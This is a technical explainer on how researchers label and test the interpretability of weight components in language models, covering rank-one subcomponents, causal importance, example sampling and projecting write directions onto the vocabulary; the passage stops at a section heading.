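# Labelling and evaluating the interpretability of weight components in language models

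## What a weight component is and what its label claims

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small model has tens of millions of weights, and a single weight in an ordinary model rarely has a meaning that a person could state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, therefore look for units that are easier to interpret. A weight component is one such unit, a part of the model's weights that researchers treat as a whole. Its label describes, in a few words or lines of code, when the component matters or what it does. A model can have thousands of components, so in practice another language model writes the labels, and researchers run automatic tests to find out how far to trust them.

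Much of the field's earlier work described activations, the intermediate numbers that a network produces while it processes a text. Goodfire, the interpretability company that led much of the recent work on weights, objects in its overview *Paper Summary* that activations are only the inputs and outputs of the model's computations. A label on a piece of the weights describes part of how the model turns those inputs into outputs.

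### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a task called next-token prediction. Most of its weights are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between positions. Their query and key matrices together set how strongly one position draws on each earlier one, and their value and output matrices set what information moves. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An up-projection matrix widens the vector,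 a simple nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a down-projection matrix shrinks it again.

Two measures of prediction come up often. Cross-entropy is the average, over a text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. KL divergence compares two predicted distributions *P* and *Q* by summing *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A component can matter by one measure but not the other. For example, if removing a component only shifts probability from one wrong token to another, the cross-entropy doesn't change, because the right token keeps its probability, but the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions is above zero.

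### Rank-one subcomponents

Most of the labelled components in recent work are rank-one subcomponents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent is the outer product of two vectors, a read direction V_c and a write direction U_c. The subcomponent takes the dot product of V_c with the incoming vector *x*, which gives a single number, V_cᵀ*x*. It then multiplies U_c by that number and adds the result to the matrix's output, so it can only add a multiple of U_c, whatever the input.

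A two-by-two case shows the arithmetic. Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (5, −1), and split it like this:

- The first subcomponent has V₁ = (1, 0) and U₁ = (3, 4), which gives a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0).
- The second has V₂ = (1, −1) and U₂ = (0, 1), which gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1).

The two matrices add up to W. For the input *x* = (2, 2), the first subcomponent's match with the input is 2, so it writes 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8). The second subcomponent's match is 2 − 2 = 0, so it writes nothing, and deleting it would not change the output for this input. For *x* = (0, 1), the first writes nothing and the second writes (0, −1).

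This split is one of infinitely many. Cutting W by columns gives two other rank-one pieces, with read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and write directions (3, 5) and (0, −1). They also add up to W, but on the input (2, 2) the first piece writes (6, 10) and the second writes (0, −2), so both are needed to get the correct answer, (6, 8). If the inputs that the matrix receives in practice all point along (1, 1) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece for each input, while the column split needs both for inputs along (1, 1). Which split is better therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

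### What parameter decomposition asks of its parts

Parameter decomposition methods use optimisation to search for a good way to split up a network's weights. They assume that a network does not use everything it knows on every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. That knowledge may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but when a text has nothing to do with the sky, deleting it should not change the output.

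Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues turn this idea into four requirements. The parts must sum to the original weights, with a remainder term for each matrix covering whatever the subcomponents miss. The model should need as few parts as possible on any given input. All the other parts should be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. Each part should also be simple. If two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone changes the output. Both therefore count as important, because unimportant parts must be removable in any combination.

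The method went through three versions in little more than a year. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in early 2025. It included three of the four requirements, namely faithfulness to the weights, minimality and simplicity. APD stored every component as a complete set of weights for the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. Users also had to fix in advance how many components an input needed, and APD estimated importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Braun and colleagues tested it only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

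*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed all three obstacles. It uses rank-one subcomponents, which take little compute, and learns how many of them each input needs. During training, it removes subcomponents by random amounts instead of using gradients to estimate their importance. SPD, too, was run on toy models. The 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adds removals that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. It also penalises subcomponents that matter too often, so that a subcomponent that matters half the time incurs a larger penalty than two that each matter a quarter of the time. The penalty is needed because one rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated functions, which makes it hard to label. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used VPD to decompose a small but complete language model.

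### Causal importance and subcomponent activation

To label a subcomponent, one has to know where in a text it is "active", and there are two reasonable definitions of that word.

Causal importance is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the model needs a subcomponent at a given token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. A value of 0 means that scaling it down by any amount, or deleting it, should not change the output. At 0.3, any strength between 0.3 and 1 should give the same output. A subcomponent fires at a token when its causal importance there passes a chosen threshold, and its firing density is the share of tokens on which it fires.

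Measuring this directly would take an impossible number of deletions, so VPD trains a second network, also a transformer, to predict it. This network takes in the vectors that enter all 24 decomposed matrices, and its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. Most labels therefore centre on a quantity predicted by a large network that nobody has interpreted, although penalties and ablation tests during training keep the predictions roughly accurate.

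Subcomponent activation is a plain calculation on the vector that enters the matrix:

a = |U| Vᵀ*x*

A subcomponent's activation is the input's match with the read direction, multiplied by the length of the write direction. In the two-by-two example, U₁ has length 5, so on the input (2, 2) the first subcomponent's activation is 5 × 2 = 10, which is also the length of the vector (6, 8) that it writes. Doubling V and halving U leaves the matrix unchanged, and the factor |U| ensures that the activation stays the same too. Flipping the signs of both U and V also leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses the activation's sign, so the sign is meaningful only when comparing inputs to the same subcomponent. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw indications that a single subcomponent was doing one job on inputs with strongly positive activations and an unrelated job on inputs with strongly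 negative ones.

A subcomponent's activation and causal importance often agree. For example, one subcomponent in the third layer's MLP matters mainly on verbs. For the phrase "I'd like to do something like this", Bushnaq and colleagues report an activation of 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", both with a causal importance of 1. On the second "like", which is not a verb, the activation is 2.9 and the causal importance is 0.

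A subcomponent can have high activation where its causal importance is low. One example is 1.attn.q:308, named for its layer (1, counting from 0), its matrix (the attention query matrix) and its index number. Its activation is high on most linking verbs (copulas), such as "is", "was" and "seems". Its causal importance, however, is usually high only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a theorem". In "the challenge is enormous", the verb matches the read direction well, but the subcomponent is not needed for the model's output.

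The reason lies in how attention works. A query subcomponent affects nothing by itself. It contributes to the attention score between the current token *t* and an earlier token *s* only in a pair with a key subcomponent, and the contribution of the pair is a product (leaving out a rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens):

(V_Qᵀ*x*_t) × (U_Qᵀ U_K) × (V_Kᵀ*x*_s)

The first factor is large on "is". But only two key subcomponents interact strongly with 1.attn.q:308. One responds to "it", and the other responds to "there", "here" and "it". When none of those words has appeared, the last factor is close to zero for every earlier token, so the product is also close to zero even though the first factor is large. A subcomponent's importance therefore depends on what the rest of the model does with its output, which activation doesn't capture because it is a local measure.

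The reverse case, high importance with no activation, should not occur. A subcomponent whose match is exactly zero writes nothing, so deleting it has no effect, and a high importance would be an error by the network that estimates importance.

Importance can depend on words that come later. The key subcomponent for "there" and "here", 1.attn.k:485, tends to be causally important on those words when a copula verb follows. The model computes the key before it has processed the verb, but the key is used only if a suitable query comes later, and the network that estimates importance reads the whole passage in both directions. A correct description of when this subcomponent matters therefore has to mention later text, even though the subcomponent cannot respond to that text.

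### The 67-million-parameter model

Most of the examples of labelled subcomponents come from the one model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. It is a standard transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. Its vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each layer has six attention heads (a head is a slice of the attention layer with its own attention pattern). Each layer also has six weight matrices, for a total of 24 in the model: query, key, value and output in the attention part, and up- and down-projection in the MLP. The decomposition leaves out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so it covers about 28 million of the 67 million parameters.

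The team allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about a quarter of them, which the team calls "alive". The rest ended training with an average causal importance below one millionth.

| Layer | Available | Alive | Average in use per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

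Here, a subcomponent is "in use" on a token if its causal importance is above zero. The model uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token, 2.1% of those alive. Layer 1 has fewer than a quarter as many live subcomponents as layer 0, with only 15 in its query matrix. Some subcomponents fire on almost every token, including one of those 15 (96.7% of tokens) and one in the same layer's key matrix (99.8%).

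The figure of roughly 10,000 could reflect the model or the settings of the method. To check, the team repeated the decomposition with half, double and four times the capacity. The number of live subcomponents, counted slightly differently as those that activate at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 throughout. The team ran the same check on transcoders, which are separately trained sparse networks that imitate a model's layers and whose units people label in similar ways. The number of live transcoder units grew almost in step with the number available. This is decent evidence that VPD's subcomponents are not simply an artefact of the capacity it was given.

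The subcomponents don't account for the model perfectly. Cross-entropy is 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, against 2.71 for the original model. It rises to 2.94 when only the subcomponents with an importance above zero at each token are kept, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The removed subcomponents were therefore still helping the model predict text, and labels on the 205 subcomponents in use won't describe that contribution.

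### Other units that get labels

A rank-one subcomponent from VPD is one choice of unit. Another, older choice comes from the singular value decomposition, which also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. It uses only the matrix itself. Its read directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are its write directions, and there can be no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD picks pieces by their effect on the model's final output over real text. Its directions need not be perpendicular, and it may find more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Allowing more pieces matters because networks seem to pack more features into a vector than the vector has entries, which is known as superposition.

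The smallest unit is a single weight. It is also a rank-one piece, with a read direction that picks out one entry of the input and a write direction that picks out one entry of the output. In dense models, a single weight is usually a poor unit because it takes part in many unrelated computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights mainly in weight-sparse transformers, language models whose training forces about 98 or 99% of the weights to exactly zero. Tens of thousands of nonzero weights remain, and the paper tests whether a short program can predict when each weight in a sample of them matters. For one weight in a model of Python code, the program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". Studying individual weights requires no learned decomposition, which might reflect its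 own training as well as the model.

One can also join several subcomponents into a group, because some operations need more than one rank-one piece (rotating a vector within a plane takes two) and some mechanisms run through several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to matter at the same tokens, choosing the grouping with the shortest description length, Σ s_i (log₂ *k* + α r_i). Here *k* is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens at which group *i* matters, r_i is the number of rank-one pieces in it, and α is a coefficient that the user sets. Merging two groups that nearly always matter together shortens the list of groups for each token, while merging two that seldom do adds pieces to the description of tokens where those pieces don't matter. One resulting group combines a value subcomponent in layer 1 with two in layer 2, and all three matter mostly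 on left angle brackets.

The procedure compares importance only at the same token position, so it cannot detect that 1.attn.q:308, which works at the verb, belongs with the key subcomponent that works at "it" several words earlier. The team found single subcomponents interpretable enough that they seldom used the groups.

### Three claims in one label

Someone who attaches the label "copula verbs" to 1.attn.q:308 could mean any of three things.

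The first is a claim about when the component matters, meaning the tokens where the model's predictions would get worse without it. For this claim, "copula verbs" is too broad, because the model can do without this subcomponent on most copula verbs. "Copula verbs after *it*, *there* or *here*" would be closer. The second is a claim about which inputs the component responds to, namely those that match its read direction. Here "copula verbs" is about right, and the longer label would be too narrow. The third is a claim about what the component does to the output, which the label doesn't describe. As far as Bushnaq and colleagues traced it, the subcomponent raises attention from the verb back to the earlier "it" or "there", mostly in one head and a little in another. They left open how that changes the words the model predicts.

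Each claim needs its own test, since evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

Conditional ablation, run on text that was not used to write the label, is the natural test of a label's claim about when a component matters. One deletes the component everywhere except at the tokens the label picks out. If the label is right, the model's predictions should hardly change, while deleting the component only at those tokens should harm predictions nearly as much as deleting it everywhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim apply this test to single weights and state that it shows when a weight is active, not what the weight computes. The program for "import" and "from" could pass perfectly without telling a reader which next tokens the weight makes more likely.

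The claim about the input pattern can be tested without deletion, by computing the activation on new text and checking whether it is large where the label applies and small elsewhere. If so, the read direction has a recognisable meaning, but the model may not use the match, as the example "the challenge is enormous" illustrates.

Testing a label's claim about the output requires changing the component and measuring how the model's predictions change. An edit by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that this claim is separate from the one about the input. They found a subcomponent in the third layer that matters on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the token "o", so that the model now tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit doesn't change how strongly any given text matches the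 read direction, so a label describing the input pattern is still as accurate as before, while a label describing the original effect on the output is now false.

For the query subcomponent that fires on 96.7% of tokens, only the third claim, about the effect of deletion, is worth making. The label "matters nearly everywhere" is accurate but almost uninformative. Deleting the subcomponent sharply reduces attention to recent tokens across the heads that had been attending to them, while deleting any other query subcomponent in the layer has no distinguishable effect of that kind.

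Everyday wording tends to blur these differences. The team describes 1.attn.k:485 as activating on words that predict copula verbs. This is fine as a claim about the input, since the words are "there", "here" and "it", and a check of activations on new text could confirm it. But a reader might also take it to mean that the subcomponent makes "is" more likely after "there", which the analysis of the attention layer does not support. The interaction that the team traced happens a step later, after the verb has appeared, when attention runs back from it to "there". Finding out whether the subcomponent also helps to predict the verb would require deleting it and checking whether the probability of "is" falls.

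## Collecting the inputs on which a component matters

To label a component, researchers usually run the model over a large sample of its training data, record the tokens at which the component matters, and give a selection of passages containing those tokens to a person or another language model to write the label. The labeller can only describe patterns that appear in the selection, so the rules for choosing passages limit how accurate the label can be.

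Bushnaq and colleagues collected the evidence for their 67-million-parameter model in four steps:

1. They ran the model over text from its training distribution, together with the network that estimates causal importance.
2. They recorded each subcomponent's firings, with the threshold set at a causal importance of 0.1, and its firing density.
3. For each subcomponent, they picked up to 30 firings at random and stored the text around each one, with 20 tokens on either side of the firing token. That makes a window of 41 tokens, or fewer near the start or end of a passage.
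4. They counted which tokens occurred at the firing positions, and which next tokens the model predicted there.

The team labelled the 10,000 subcomponents with the highest firing density, which is roughly the number of live ones. It judged that subcomponents below that cutoff fire too rarely to label reliably. Collecting the 30 examples for a subcomponent that fires once in a million tokens would take 30 million tokens of text.

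The window includes tokens after the firing token because whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what follows. The key subcomponent for "there" and "here", for instance, tends to matter only when a verb like "is" comes next. The half of the window before the firing token can be too short. The query subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 matters on verbs like "is" when "it" or "there" came earlier, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that this subcomponent often reacts to an "it" quite far back, even in an unrelated earlier sentence. If the "it" is more than 20 tokens before the verb, the stored window shows the verb but not the "it" that made the subcomponent matter.

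Position in the passage is also hard to see in this evidence. Two query subcomponents in layer 1 tend to activate on the tokens just after the first token of a passage, whatever those tokens are, and the automatic labels missed this. The labeller gets no position numbers, so it can infer position only from windows cut short on the left by the start of the passage. That can be enough, since it labelled one output subcomponent in the same layer "first token of the sequence".

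### Token tables

The stored windows cover at most 30 firings, while the token counts cover every firing in the run. Bushnaq and colleagues rank the counts in two ways, by recall and by pointwise mutual information (PMI), and show the labeller the top of each list. Their paper doesn't spell out either formula. On the standard definitions, for a token *t*:

recall(*t*) = (firings on *t*) / (all firings)

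PMI(*t*) = log₂ [ P(*t* and firing) / (P(*t*) × P(firing)) ]

PMI compares how often the component fires on the token with how often it would if its firing were independent of the token. A value of 0 means no association, and each additional point doubles the ratio of the observed frequency to the expected one.

Take an invented subcomponent that fires 1,000 times in a million tokens, a density of 0.1%. The token "is" makes up 1% of the text, and 600 of the firings fall on it, so "is" and a firing coincide at 0.06% of positions. If they were independent, they would coincide at 1% × 0.1% = 0.001% of positions. The ratio is 60, and log₂ 60 is about 5.9. The other rows work the same way:

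| Token | Occurrences | Firings on it | Recall | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 10,000 | 600 | 60% | 5.9 |
| seems | 200 | 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| the | 50,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.0 |
| dawned | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 10.0 |

Recall puts common tokens at the top. It gives "the" 5%, even though the subcomponent fires on "the" no more often than on the average token. PMI removes "the" but puts "dawned" first based on only two occurrences. A token near the top of both lists is a much better clue than a token near the top of just one.

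A token's PMI with a subcomponent is at most −log₂(firing density), which it reaches when the subcomponent fires on every occurrence of the token. For the query subcomponent that fires on 96.7% of tokens, this maximum is about 0.05, so its PMI table is close to useless, and its 30 windows are nearly a random sample of text. In the online discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that if a layer used many circuits on every token, they would be hard to separate even during decomposition, before any labelling.

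Neither ranking accounts for context. A table of input tokens for 1.attn.q:308 could list the verbs on which it fires, but only the windows could show the "it" or "there" that came before. Another weakness of the output-token tables is that they describe what the model predicts at the firing positions, whether or not the subcomponent contributes to the prediction.

### Importance or activation, and how much of it

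Researchers could choose the passages by subcomponent activation instead of causal importance. Activation takes less compute and doesn't depend on a second network's estimates. But the sample for 1.attn.q:308 would then fill with the many linking verbs on which the subcomponent is active but not causally important.

The team worked out which verbs this subcomponent matters on by comparing passages where its activation was high but its importance was low with passages where both were high. The evidence collected for automatic labelling doesn't allow this comparison, because it includes only windows around firings and gives activation and importance only for the tokens that fire, since the values are considered noisy elsewhere. A labeller therefore sees many cases where the subcomponent matters but has to guess where it stops mattering. Near-misses are not hard to collect. *Massive Activations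 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of units that describe activations, gathers up to 50 passages per unit in which a similar unit fires but the unit itself doesn't, though it uses them to test descriptions, not to write them.

Causal importance needs a threshold, because the estimating network gives many subcomponents small values that are hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues defend their choice of 0.1 with a reconstruction test. At each token they kept every subcomponent above the threshold at full strength and deleted the rest:

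| Threshold | Cross-entropy | Share of the original training compute that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 barely increases the loss, while raising it to 0.5 increases the loss eight times as much. The higher threshold also makes the examples for a subcomponent much more alike, judging by the team's intruder detection scores. These results are a good reason to ignore weak firings in general, but a weaker reason to ignore those of any particular subcomponent. The loss is averaged over all tokens and subcomponents, so a subcomponent whose importance hovers around 0.05 on some rare kind of text could matter there without noticeably changing the average.

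The threshold is a convention, however. The team uses 0.01 when it groups subcomponents. When it counts live subcomponents, it prefers average importance to a count of firings, because small, meaningless firings make it hard to choose a cutoff. Firing densities are therefore comparable only at the same threshold. Single weights in weight-sparse transformers have no trained estimate of importance, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead find the relevant positions by ablation.

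### Strongest examples and random samples

Few methods pick at random from the passages on which a component fires. Most automatic labelling is done on the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a very large set. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), the usual practice is still to show a language model the passages on which a unit is most active. *FADE* (2025) is typical. For each unit, it keeps the 1,000 passages with the highest peak activation, the top 0.001% of its data, and works from 15 of them. The large pool protects against outliers, but *FADE* acknowledges that more complex sampling could do better.

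*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known reason to distrust the inputs that activate a component most. It studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each neuron, it examined the ten sentences in a collection that activated the neuron most.

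On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector for questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one collection would have chosen a clear and confident label, but each collection would have led to a different one.

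Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a neuron's range or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 neuron sets but only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. However, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. As a control, the annotators also read sentences ranked along random directions in BERT's activation space, which have no particular reason to stand for anything. Both found a pattern in 27 of 33 of these sets, about the same rate as for neurons.

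Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one cluster and to share a topic or form, whatever the direction represents. The researchers also suggest annotator error as a cause, and they recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets.

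BERT's neurons in this experiment had an activation for every sentence, whereas VPD trains its subcomponents to matter on few tokens, so the size of the effect may be different for VPD. Newer work also finds a difference between the top of the activation range and the rest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorted sparse autoencoder units into five groups by accuracy on an interpretability test. In the best group, accuracy stayed high from the most strongly activating examples down to the weakest, while in the other four it fell more steeply. A label written from the top examples would therefore be fairly reliable for the most interpretable units but misleading for many of the rest, and the top examples alone don't show which kind a unit is.

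One remedy is to mix strong and weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows its labellers up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, for a total of at most 30. VPD also uses 30 examples but samples them at random, so they represent firings in proportion to how often they occur. Ranking firings by causal importance would be of limited use, because the scale stops at 1 and many firings tie at that maximum.

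Random sampling can miss rare uses. If 5% of a subcomponent's firings belong to a second role, a sample of 30 has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of containing none of them. If the share is 1%, the chance is 74%. Random sampling also does not address the main complaint of Bolukbasi and colleagues, because all the windows come from the model's training text. A label that fits that broad mixture of English and code may not fit another kind of text.

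### Positive and negative activations

A subcomponent can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The overall sign is arbitrary, so the sign on verbs alone is uninformative, but it may be important that the activation has opposite signs on verbs and dates.

Some algebra shows how this can come about. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one pieces that do unrelated jobs and happen to write in opposite directions, U V₁ᵀ and −U V₂ᵀ. Their sum is

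U V₁ᵀ − U V₂ᵀ = U (V₁ − V₂)ᵀ

which is again a single rank-one piece. Inputs that match V₁ give it a positive activation, and it writes a multiple of U. Inputs that match V₂ give it a negative activation, and it writes a multiple of −U. The decomposition loses no accuracy by merging the two pieces. If no token needs both jobs, the number of pieces in use per token doesn't change either, so a penalty on that number gives no reason to keep them apart.

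Bushnaq and colleagues point to a toy construction, ping-pong superposition, in which the problem is worse. It packs 64 small circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share neurons, and each group adds up to one rank-one matrix. A decomposition that minimised only the number of subcomponents in use could therefore stop at eight subcomponents that each cover eight circuits.

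VPD's extra penalty on subcomponents that matter often is meant to split such mergers. The team warns that too small a penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated meanings. It suggests starting with half the weight of the main penalty, the setting it used for the 67-million-parameter model. Even so, the team saw signs of subcomponents with several roles, usually two, in some VPD decompositions. It doesn't say how many there were, or whether any were in the decomposition with the published labels.

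A component may have different roles when its activation is positive and when it is negative, and the choice of passages affects whether a labeller can notice this. Ranking passages by signed activation shows only one end of the range. Causal importance has no sign, so a random sample of firings mixes both roles, and a labeller who sees only the text may settle on a vague description that covers both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore print the signed activation next to each firing token and tell the labeller that positive and negative examples may correspond to two distinct roles.

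At least one published label uses this information. The value subcomponent 1.attn.v:346 "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)". Function words are words such as "of" and "the" that mainly serve the grammar. This looks more like one distinction than two unrelated jobs, since writing U for one class and −U for the other is an efficient way to signal a word's class to later layers. But the sign can't show whether a component makes one distinction or does two unrelated jobs. It also doesn't help detect a merger of two jobs that write in the same direction, because both then have activations of the same sign.

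### Earlier decompositions read by hand

Before VPD, researchers themselves looked at examples to interpret the parts of decomposed language models. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) did this for a method called L3D. Its parts, called subnetworks, are directions in which one could change the model's weights, and they don't add up to the weights themselves. For each text, L3D compares the model's output with its output on a second, randomly chosen text. It computes the gradient of the divergence between the two, which is how the divergence would respond to a tiny change in each weight. It then learns a set of directions so that it can approximate each gradient using only a few of them.

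To find the texts on which a subnetwork matters, Chrisman and colleagues measure the absolute size of its contribution to the gradient, averaged over ten comparison texts. They applied the method to one attention block, split into 100 subnetworks, in an eight-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. For each subnetwork, they listed the five texts it affected most out of 10,000 new ones, each 16 tokens long, and the next-token scores that would change most after a small step in the subnetwork's direction.

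Some of the lists are easy to read. All five texts for one subnetwork end in "Once upon", and the most affected next token is "a". Another has five texts ending in "Thank", followed by "you". The texts for a third end in phrases like "Lily and", where the model has to predict a second child's name. The authors judged that most of the subnetworks corresponded to a computation that people can interpret, and left the annotation to the reader.

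This impression comes from top examples, so it has all the weaknesses that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. The top five texts for one subnetwork are mostly about children playing, often in the park, but L3D used that subnetwork for 41% of inputs, and five texts reveal little about so broad a role. Another subnetwork's top examples combine "shook his", completed by "head", with "look at each", completed by "other". It may handle set phrases in general, or it may have two roles with opposite signs. The lists can't distinguish between these possibilities because they rank both texts and tokens by absolute size.

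Chrisman and colleagues describe the ten subnetworks in the main text as cherry-picked, although an appendix lists all those that were in use. The decomposition also left a reconstruction error of 40%. Moving a model's weights along a subnetwork mainly changed the outputs that the subnetwork was supposed to handle, but they tested this only on toy models with known structure. For the story model, they neither changed any weights nor checked a reading against further text.

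Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used far less text and tested their interpretations further. They applied SPD, VPD's predecessor, to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2-small, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, a decomposition can reach the right answers through a new shortcut, built from weights that the two sentences don't otherwise need. To discourage this, they often swapped in decomposed versions of only some layers, chosen at random, so that a shortcut could not depend on the rest of the decomposition being present.

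The decomposition produced 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two "basketball" subcomponents were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one "golf" subcomponent was active only on "Woods". These names are guesses if they rest only on where the subcomponents are active, because the decomposition compared each of these tokens with only a dozen or so others. A subcomponent that is active only on "Woods" across two sentences could stand for golf, the golfer, the surname or the token itself.

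Christensen and Smith therefore went back to the original model and suppressed each subcomponent's pair of directions in its weight matrix:

W ← W − (ûᵀ W v̂) û v̂ᵀ

Here û and v̂ are the write and read directions, scaled to length 1. The formula removes the matrix's whole effect from v̂ to û, which can be more than the subcomponent's own. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the first subcomponent has a strength of 5, but the formula removes 5.8 because the second subcomponent contributes another 0.8 along the same directions.

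Suppressing the "Woods" directions sharply lowered the probability of "golf". For Bryant, the largest drop in "basketball" required suppressing a direction on both the first name and the last. The researchers think this is because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, while "Tiger" alone doesn't suggest a person. Each edit had little effect on the other sentence. To check that the result held beyond these two examples, they also tried the edits on 100 simple factual sentences that GPT-5 wrote, and unrelated facts stayed largely intact.

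The edited model still answered Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so "golf" is too broad a name for the subcomponent. The suppressed directions lead from the athlete to the sport, and the link from the sport to the athlete must run through other weights. A more accurate label would be something like "Tiger Woods plays golf", though there is little evidence even for that. The paper gives no separate results for other golfers, for other facts about Woods, or for the word "woods" in a sentence about trees, any of which could show that the subcomponent does something broader or narrower than its name suggests.

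## Reading a component's effect on the output from its weights

The passages on which a component fires show when it matters, but not how it affects the model's predictions. Its weights can suggest this without any text. If a component writes into the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores, one matrix multiplication gives a list of the tokens whose scores the component raises or lowers. This list is a hypothesis about the component's effect, to be tested later by changing the model.

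### Projecting the write direction

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector w_t for each token *t* in the vocabulary. The dot product of w_t and the residual stream vector is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

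A subcomponent of the last layer's down-projection matrix adds (Vᵀ*x*)U to the residual stream, so it adds this much to the logit of token *t*:

(Vᵀ*x*) × (w_t · U)

Only the first factor depends on the text. Projecting the write direction onto the vocabulary means computing the second factor for every token and sorting the results.

As an example, an invented model has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens. A subcomponent has the write direction U = (1, 0.5, 0), and before the subcomponent writes anything, each token has a probability of 25%.

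| Token | Unembedding vector | Projection | Probability if Vᵀ*x* = 1 | Probability if Vᵀ*x* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 84% | 1% |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 11% | 8% |
| ran | (0, −2, 1) | −1 | 3% | 34% |
| his | (−2, 1, 0) | −1.5 | 2% | 57% |

A reasonable first label is "raises *her*, lowers *his*". A token with a positive projection can still become less likely. In the table, "the" has a positive projection, yet its probability falls from 25% to 11% because the logit of "her" rises by much more. Only tokens near the top of the list can be expected to gain probability.

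A reader can also get the sign of the effect wrong. When the input's match with the read direction is negative, the subcomponent raises the tokens at the bottom of the list. The subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues changed in their emoticon edit has a negative match where it fires, so to make the model predict "o" they had to point the new write direction away from that token's unembedding vector. Anyone projecting the edited weights without checking the sign of the match on real text would wrongly conclude that the subcomponent suppresses "o".

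Most models also normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding. Dividing a vector by its length scales every logit by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. If the normalisation also scales each entry by a learned weight, one can multiply these weights into the unembedding vectors beforehand.

### Projecting the read direction

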